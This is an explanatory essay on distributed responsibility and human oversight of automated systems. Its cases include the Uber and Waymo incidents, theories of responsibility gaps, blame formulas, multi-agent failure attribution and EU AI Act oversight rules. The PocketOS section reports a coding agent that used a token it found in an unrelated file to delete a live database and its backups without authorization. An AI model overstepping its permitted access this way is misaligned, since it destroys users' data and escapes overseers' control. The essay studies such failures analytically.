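The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The design therefore relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system did not alert her until about 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

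Vasquez first told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and not using her phones, according to an early NTSB report. Video from inside the car contradicted this. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that the NTSB found she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and visual distraction by the phone as the reason for that failure.

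The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and that its test division had no separate safety department or formal safety plan. Managers rarely checked the in-car videos to see whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB concluded that Uber had done too little about complacency, a foreseeable problem when the job is to watch a car that mostly drives well. It also faulted Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

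Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Critics see the case as an example of a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person absorbs the blame for a whole system. The NTSB's findings partly support this view, since most of the conditions that made her inattention deadly were outside her control. But an operator watching the road would probably have had time to brake.

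Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Nobody could test that claim on the real event, and a system adjusted after an accident should handle that accident well. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads. Someone outside the company would then have to examine how its software, operators and managers depend on one another.

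### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and that the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to congestion.

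By Waymo's own account, requests piled up, as they would in any queue when one cause makes many machines send requests at once. How long the cars waited is less clear. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had earlier described such details as trade secrets.

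The number of stalled cars is uncertain. The SFCTA puts it at over 1,500, but Waymo told the state regulator that only 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The larger figure may count stops rather than cars, since one car can stop at several junctions. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, referred to Waymo's data on "stoppage events" in comments filed with the regulator, which fits that reading.

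The SFCTA reports that at least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve robotaxis by hand at least 63 times. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

Waymo could monitor its fleet but had too little capacity to answer the cars' requests for help. Police officers and firefighters at the scene could not direct the cars remotely and depended on a company hotline, which the blackout had also overloaded. Remote assistance may also have failed because the blackout knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes. More staff would shorten the queue for assistance but could not help a car that had lost its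 connection. Outsiders cannot separate the two causes without waiting times and connection records.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It has since given them more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the March hearing that it had introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Waymo says its confirmation requests were a precaution from the early days of the service, and that it is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

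Fewer requests would make another backlog less likely, but they would also mean fewer human checks at junctions where the lights have failed. The 7,000 crossings are somewhat reassuring, though Waymo does not say how often a person had confirmed the decision to cross. Missy Cummings, who also ran the drone experiment with Mitchell, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Such rules could require companies to report the staffing and waiting times that Waymo has kept private.

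### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In late April 2026, probably on the 24th, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane identified the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

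The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system separate from the live one. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token to do this, a code that lets a program give commands to a service. It searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

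PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the company had not realised that the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation or checking whether it came from work on the test version. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data.

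PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy of its data, and its customers lost reservations and sign-ups that they needed for the weekend, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the missing data from its off-site disaster backups.

No human overseer had a chance to act. The developer knew about the task in staging but not what the token allowed. Railway's software could check the token but had no information about the task. The agent could delete the database, though no one had authorized it to. Either a token limited to web addresses or a delay before deletion took effect would have interrupted this sequence of events. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious.

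Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. That seems fair, but PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere. Crane had a reason to stress his suppliers' faults, and Railway had one to stress the recovery.

The agent's written "confession" is the weakest evidence in the case. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a new explanation that may fit the events without showing what led to the action. The Verge advises caution for this reason. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence of what it did, although it would not fully explain why.

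### Hindsight, near misses and missing comparisons

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows which warning mattered. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical conflict ended judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, and thought they would have predicted it. A reconstructed map of the Überlingen collision shows only the two crossing aircraft, while the Zurich controller also had an Airbus to land, a faulty phone and technicians working around him. To recognise the conflict, he would have had to combine the printed flight strips with the radar picture.

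Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person knew at each moment. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began a second analysis of the collision by building a more detailed timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline can show that information was available, but not whether a reasonable person would have noticed it. Experiments on attention are better suited to that question.

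Accident reports also leave out the times when the same arrangement worked. Zurich had run quiet nights with one active controller for years. Without a count of those nights and of the near misses during them, nobody can calculate how much the practice raised the risk. Similarly, if overseers were distracted in eight out of ten crashes but are also distracted on eight out of ten uneventful trips, the crashes provide no evidence that distraction is dangerous.

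Drozdowski and Michalski supply part of the missing comparison for TCAS. They found one instruction for every 6,567 flight hours and many wrong responses, but they could not determine how much the wrong responses reduced safety, because dangerous encounters were too rare and the outcome also depended on what the other aircraft did. A record of TCAS instructions also does not show how many collisions the system has prevented, since many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway.

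The choice of cases adds another bias. These five are well known because people died, markets fell, a city's streets jammed or a founder's post spread widely. Each also involves a failed link between actors, so the cases help explain how networks fail but can't show how often failed links cause accidents. The selection leaves out crashes with a single broken part and failures that companies settle in private.

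Near misses can show the same weaknesses as fatal accidents before anyone has died. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told them to climb. About 100 people were hurt in the last-second manoeuvre. The pilots of the Tupolev faced the same contradiction seventeen months later, when there was still no clear international rule about which instruction to follow.

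## Who is responsible when many actors cause the outcome

After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the loss, who was to blame, who had to explain it, or who had to repair it or pay. The causes included the agent's command, the access token PocketOS had left in a file, and Railway's practice of storing backups in the same volume as the data. Blame also depends on what each actor knew and could reasonably have done.

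A duty to explain can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A car rental firm that lost its weekend bookings could expect an explanation from PocketOS, its supplier, even if PocketOS had taken every precaution. Repairing the damage is separate from both explaining it and being at fault for it. Railway restored the missing data from its own disaster backups, but that did not settle whether it had been at fault.

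Courts also separate payment from blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. If one of two wrongdoers has no money, the other pays everything. The rule protects the victim, but it makes the sum someone pays a poor guide to their share of the blame.

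### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson thought officials should answer personally for their own contributions. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish leaders for things they could not control. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual is held responsible.

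Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of "many hands" to software in 1996. Different teams and companies write the parts of a program, and a fault may lie in how two parts fit together. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of owning software while refusing liability for it.

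When it is unclear who did what, better records can solve the problem. On the imaginary power grid, where two switching operations together overloaded a line, complete records would show exactly what each operator did. But they would not help much in assigning responsibility, because neither action was careless given what that operator knew.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that responsibility in such networks does not belong to separate actors. Their example is a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose wristband warns him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on technicians, on his parents and on sensor data that they only partly understand. Kropp and Renner add that when people in a network coordinate less, they know less about one another and responsibility becomes more fragmented.

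That fits the grid operators well. But if only the network is responsible, an injured person has nobody to question, and Thompson's objection to blaming the whole organisation applies again. The argument is more useful for deciding who should look after what in future. Kropp and Renner use "responsibility" only for that forward-looking duty, and call the duty to answer for past actions "accountability".

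### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands can arise without any machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a further difficulty, the responsibility gap, which he attributed to machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine because they know how it works and can control what it does. If its behaviour changes with experience, neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias argued that it would then be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine cannot be held responsible instead.

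Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* divides the problem of responsibility into several gaps: there may be no one to blame, no one who can explain the outcome to the people affected or to the public, or no one who takes care to prevent harm. A system can have one of these gaps without the others.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because holding people and things responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

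Königs (2022) raises a different objection in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, granting that gaps may exist but challenging those who worry about them to explain why they matter. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that nobody who properly understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" can accept that a responsibility gap exists and remain indifferent to it.

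The PocketOS deletion is a good test of both sides. The case for a responsibility gap is that nobody told the agent to look for a token or delete a volume. The developer had given it a routine task, and Anthropic, which made the underlying model, could not have predicted that particular command.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue against a responsibility gap in *The accountability vacuum*. When a machine "decides" to delete a live system, they write, people have always defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. In their view, calling the system "autonomous" hides those choices. The choices are easy to identify at PocketOS, where people had left a token that the machine found. A new employee who found the same token could have caused the same loss, and nobody would need a new theory of responsibility to criticise the people who had left it there.

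On these facts the critics have the better case, because there is plenty of blame and the difficulty is dividing it. The case for a responsibility gap would be stronger if PocketOS had limited the token and kept separate backups, and the agent had still destroyed the data through a flaw nobody knew about. No person would have been careless, yet the agent would have done something that people would blame an employee for.

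In practice, Königs's question is what the customers have lost if they get their data and money back but nobody is to blame. They probably still lack an explanation and some assurance that it will not happen again, and someone can owe them both without being guilty of anything. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by declaring that they do. For example, a company might promise in advance to answer for whatever its agent does. That could create a duty to explain or to pay, but it is harder to see how a promise could make someone guilty of harm they had no way to prevent.

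*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful in a network because not knowing who was responsible calls for better records, while a control misalignment calls for changing who may do what.

### The moral crumple zone

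An organisation under pressure to hold somebody responsible may pick the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which critics applied to the Tempe prosecution. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, an operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had handed them control of the aircraft without warning.

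The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are opposite errors, too little blame and too much, but the first can lead to the second. If nobody seems responsible for what a system did, the person who was closest to it is an obvious candidate for blame.

The person closest to the outcome is sometimes at fault, however. The Tempe operator could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. A person is a moral crumple zone to the extent that they are blamed for more than they could control, so identifying one requires evidence about the time, information and authority they had.

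Approval gates make this mistake easy because they attach a person's name to each action. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, overseers had less than 15 seconds to check each exam answer. In a real university, the log would record which overseer accepted a wrong grade, but probably not which manager set the pace.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to ensure, before any harm occurs, that somebody is in a position to be responsible. This is the purpose of meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis, which they adapted from work on free will. They set two conditions:

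- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so its behaviour would change if those reasons changed.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer. The mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only the temperature. Tracking does not require anyone to operate the controls, so a self-driving car can track its passenger's reasons while the passenger reads a book.

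A system can also track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but does not account for the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Each manoeuvre responds to an immediate reason, but the trip as a whole does not respond to the driver's longer-term one. An overseer who checked the manoeuvres one by one would find nothing wrong.

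Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. Applied to PocketOS, they would have required roughly the following:

| Property | At PocketOS |
|---|---|
| People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the AI stays within them | A limit that kept the agent inside the test version |
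| People and AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation | A shared and correct record of what the token allowed |
| A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system | A chance for the developer to see and stop a deletion before anyone held them responsible for it |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | A named person who grants access to live data and knows what that involves |

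The first property separates what a system can do from what it ought to do. In the paper's example, a hammer can injure someone, but its acceptable use is to drive nails. The token was meant to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data. The third property closely resembles the matching principle of Flemisch and colleagues.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through discussions among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. The list is therefore a reasonable set of questions for a designer, but it is not evidence that systems with these properties do less harm.

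### Several principals, several agents

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. Baum and colleagues observe that the original theory's tracking condition leaves open whose reasons a system should respond to when several principals direct several agents. For example, two developers may give their agents requests that a single program could satisfy. Even if each agent tracks its own developer's reasons perfectly, the merged program may satisfy neither request. If the requests cannot both be met, no system can track both developers' reasons.

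The tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, which is too weak for a network unless that person understands how the connected systems work together. Each grid operator understood their own grid and their role in it, so both satisfy the condition if an assessor treats the grids as separate systems. Neither does if the assessor treats the connected grids as one system, although a reliability coordinator who watched the whole region would. Assessors can therefore extend the conditions to a network, but only after someone decides where the system's boundary lies.

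Because nobody can approve every small step an agent takes, Baum and colleagues want the principal to set out a "normative agenda" beforehand, consisting of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards the principal inspects what happened and revises the agenda. Under what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, the principal owes an explanation if harm occurs, even without being at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions.

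The main example has one principal, a research leader, and one agent, which answers her email. The account is harder to apply when there are more principals or agents. Suppose her agent tells a conference organiser that a certain student cannot travel this month, and a co-supervisor's agent tells the same organiser that someone in the group is having surgery. Neither message breaks either agenda, but together they reveal the student's medical condition.

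Each leader can explain one of the two messages. Neither knew what the other's agent would send, so neither could have prevented the disclosure by writing a better agenda, unless it banned almost any mention of colleagues. Strict answerability depends on having had the opportunity to take precautions, and the leaders would have had that opportunity only if they had agreed on a common rule.

One advantage of the account in a network is that two people can each owe a full explanation of the same event, whereas blame and payment usually have to be divided. The organiser or the student could ask both leaders what their agents sent and why, without first working out who was more at fault.

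### Degrees of responsibility

If several actors contributed to a harm, it would help to measure how much each one's choice mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a simple formula. An actor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before this actor's choice became decisive. If the actor was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

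Suppose two reviewers both approve a harmful action. If both approvals were required, either reviewer could have stopped it alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If one approval was enough, the other reviewer would also have had to refuse, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. In general, if *n* reviewers approve and *m* approvals are enough, *n* − *m* others must refuse before any one reviewer could stop the action, and each scores 1 / (*n* − *m* + 1).

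| Case | *k* | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals, both required | 0 | 1 |
| Two approvals, one sufficient | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten approvals, one sufficient | 9 | 1/10 |
| Candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate wins 11–0, each winning voter | 5 | 1/6 |

These scores can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of a total. When both approvals were required, each approver scores 1, for a total of 2. The grid operators also score 1 each, since the line would have stayed within its limit if either had held back.

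The formula also quantifies one risk of adding approvers. If any one of ten people can release an action, each has little effect on the outcome and may feel that refusing is pointless. Requiring all ten to agree lets each of them block the action, though social loafing may still make them less careful.

The degree of responsibility measures causation, not blame. A reviewer who studied the request and was deceived gets the same score as one who approved it unread. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, though they thought moral judgements would need both.

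### Adding knowledge, cost and coordination

To account for what an actor knew, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected before acting. They average the degree of responsibility over all the situations the actor considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

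The same calculation applies to a reviewer whose approval is required and who is sure that a colleague will approve too. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the request is harmful, her degree of blame is 0.02. If reading the request would have raised her estimate to 90%, her degree of blame is 0.9 by the standard of what she should have known. The formula does not determine which standard applies. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a lawyer who argues that a doctor should have known about a drug's side effects. For an overseer, the choice of standard depends partly on whether she had time to read the request.

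Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take account of time and other costs. They compare what the actor did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (reduction in the probability of harm) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

The probabilities are those the actor believed, or should have believed. *N* is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the actor. The final score is the highest result among the alternatives. The formula captures why people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person, even when the sacrifice would have worked.

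Suppose that an overseer's approving a request unread carries a 5% risk of harm and that reading it first would cut the risk to 1%, a reduction of 0.04. If reading takes 10 minutes and *N* is 40, blameworthiness is 0.04 × 30/40, or 0.03. If reading would also leave other machines waiting, and the reading time and delay together count as 30 minutes, blameworthiness falls to 0.01. An employer who gives each overseer more machines therefore reduces the overseer's blame for any one mistake. The formula also applies to the employer, who may have had a cheap alternative such as hiring another person.

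This version fails when many people act at once. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects that at least 10 others will overfish, so each believes that holding back would make no difference. Under this version, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

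Their solution is to ask first what the group could have done together and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen as a group deserve little blame if they shared no language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, then divides the group's blame among its members by averaging how much each one adds across every order in which they could have joined the group.

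Suppose the two grid operators could together have cut the probability of an overload by 0.8 with a phone call that took almost no effort. Operator A could also have cut it by 0.4 alone, by waiting a minute before switching, while B could have done nothing alone. If A joins the group first, A adds 0.4 and B then adds another 0.4. If B joins first, B adds 0 and A then adds 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, A contributes 0.6 and B contributes 0.2, which add up to the group's 0.8.

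A 1985 theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, the actors' names make no difference, and an actor who contributes more to every possible group never gets a smaller share. Some philosophers would reject the first condition. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compares a group's blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided among them.

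The results also depend heavily on what each person believed the others would do. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wants passed. A member who voted no scores 0.073 if she thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and 0.125 if she thought it was 40%. Even a member who voted yes scores 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. This is reasonable in a network, where a colleague who foresaw the problem and kept quiet may share the blame. But an investigator would have to estimate the beliefs and costs, so the precise scores matter less than the questions the investigator must ask to calculate them.

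### Tracing failures among AI agents

All these measures assume that somebody knows what each actor did and what would otherwise have happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can work this out for teams of AI agents. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and its decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

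The models' best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found a similar gap on the part of the dataset that uses a hand-built system. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was given the whole log and named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It usually blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, which would not help anyone fix the system.

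Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues had three experts label 289 failures independently, and the experts differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might think it was fine to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that earlier tests marked many reasonable answers as wrong. The models did much better when the researchers sampled several answers from each one and compared them with all the experts' views.

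Choosing the earliest decisive error also makes responsibility depend on the order of events, even when the order has nothing to do with fault. On the imaginary grid, either operator could have prevented the overload, so both switching operations were decisive, and the rule would assign responsibility to whoever switched first.

Other tests have the opposite weakness and reward guesswork. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) showed that on some sets of failures, always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, usually because that is where the agent gave up. When a rerun could confirm which step was decisive, the same rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif also found that at realistic failure rates, only 6% to 25% of the runs that automatic monitors flagged had failed. They recommend using such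 monitors to decide which runs a person should review first.

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the dataset is less informative about failures that arise from a combination of causes, because each of its failures has a single cause by design.

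### Repairing a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether changing one action made the agent succeed, instead of relying on labels. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. Each run had only one working agent, so the study did not test a network, but it is the best current evidence on whether one model can find and correct another's mistake.

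In the first part, the autopsy, 13 models each analyzed 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. The models were told that the run had failed but not why. For each run, the model chose one step and a different action to take there. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They then subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action from the success rate with the new action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help.

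The best of the 13 models, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 32. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Small errors in diagnosis could change whether the agent succeeded. In one run, nine models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts when it repeated its original action.

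The second part tested live oversight. Five models watched 87 runs without knowing that 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. They saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect, and could replace one action per run. They raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but in only 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. The models were therefore good at noticing trouble, but they lost most of the possible gain by choosing the wrong moment or the wrong action.

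OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining failures afterwards (the autopsy) but the weakest at preventing them. On the same 62 runs, it gained 45 points in the autopsy and 31 in live oversight. As a live overseer, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. Of the four models tested in both roles, only this one had a significant gap between them, so the finding may be specific to that model. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a live overseer by how well it explains past failures.

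A successful repair also does not identify who or what was at fault. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step could fix the run, so the test shows what would have prevented the harm without establishing blame.

Replay would be much harder in a network. The researchers could restore the shop exactly because it was a simulation with one agent. A company's systems include other people's agents, outside services and employees who remember what happened, and nobody can reset all of them. Good records are a partial substitute. According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that complete logs and a reproducible environment made it easier to trace failures among several agents.

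Even perfect replay would miss some causes if it could change only one action at a time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 multi-agent runs in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. In the email example, deleting either agent's message would have protected the student, so a replay would show two successful repairs but not that the two research leaders had never agreed on what their agents could disclose.

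## What laws ask of human overseers

Laws on oversight assign duties before anything has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and identifying people at a distance by their faces. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act gives duties to the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its oversight rules place no duties on the individual employee who monitors the system.

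The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the provider's side. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore supply it in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
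- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A provider can build a stop button more easily than it can make overseers aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that an overseer who knows about the bias may still follow a wrong answer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) find it odd that the Act singles out this bias when exhaustion, low motivation and many other biases also matter. They add that the Act's list mentions the system's output but not its input. An overseer who cannot see that the machine misread a date of birth may find its conclusion reasonable.

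The power to override helps only if the overseer can tell when the machine is wrong, and people often can't when it is better at the task than they are. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, though a court could decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at fifteen seconds each.

The stop button is a safeguard only if the system is safe once stopped, and in a network that depends on what the other actors are doing. A robotaxi that halts at a dark junction can block an ambulance. In the 2010 market crash, many firms' systems paused automatically, which removed buyers that others needed. A provider can test whether its own system stops safely, but it may not know what else relies on that system.

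Article 14 has one rule that requires more than one overseer. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because two-person crews in flight simulators missed as much as people working alone. But face-matching software tends to pick out people who look alike, so both reviewers may still accept the same false match. EU or national law may also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to a person's detention.

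The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor.

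These duties fit the evidence better than the duty about automation bias, because an organisation can give someone authority and support. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. An employer could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority and then give them far more than they could read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that breaches the duty to provide "necessary support".

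### When the duties start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet bind anyone. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of either article.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
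| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row covers a type and model of system, including units sold later. A company could buy a hiring system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the provider had first sold the same model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design.

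The amendments also moved AI in machinery, such as factory robots, from the AI Act to machinery law. The Commission must carry over the design requirements, including Article 14, by August 2028. It is not required to carry over Article 26, so a factory's duties to its overseers will have to come from other law.

Another change softened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The stricter wording of Article 26 will still apply for overseers of high-risk systems.

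### A rule written for a network

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers algorithmic trading, requires a trading firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue (an exchange or similar market) to which it is connected. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

The firm must also monitor in real time all algorithmic trading under its code, including its clients' trading and activity that spans several markets (article reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation). Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function must do this monitoring.

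A trader could not do all this alone. The trader may see only one strategy, and may earn more if it keeps running, whereas a risk team can add up the orders of every strategy and client and has less reason to be optimistic. Firms must also make some decisions long before the trading day. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the UK regulator's copy of the same rules, requires a firm to establish how it will develop and test an algorithm before using it. The European Commission explains in the preamble that different risks need different controls, so firms need checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and further checks afterwards.

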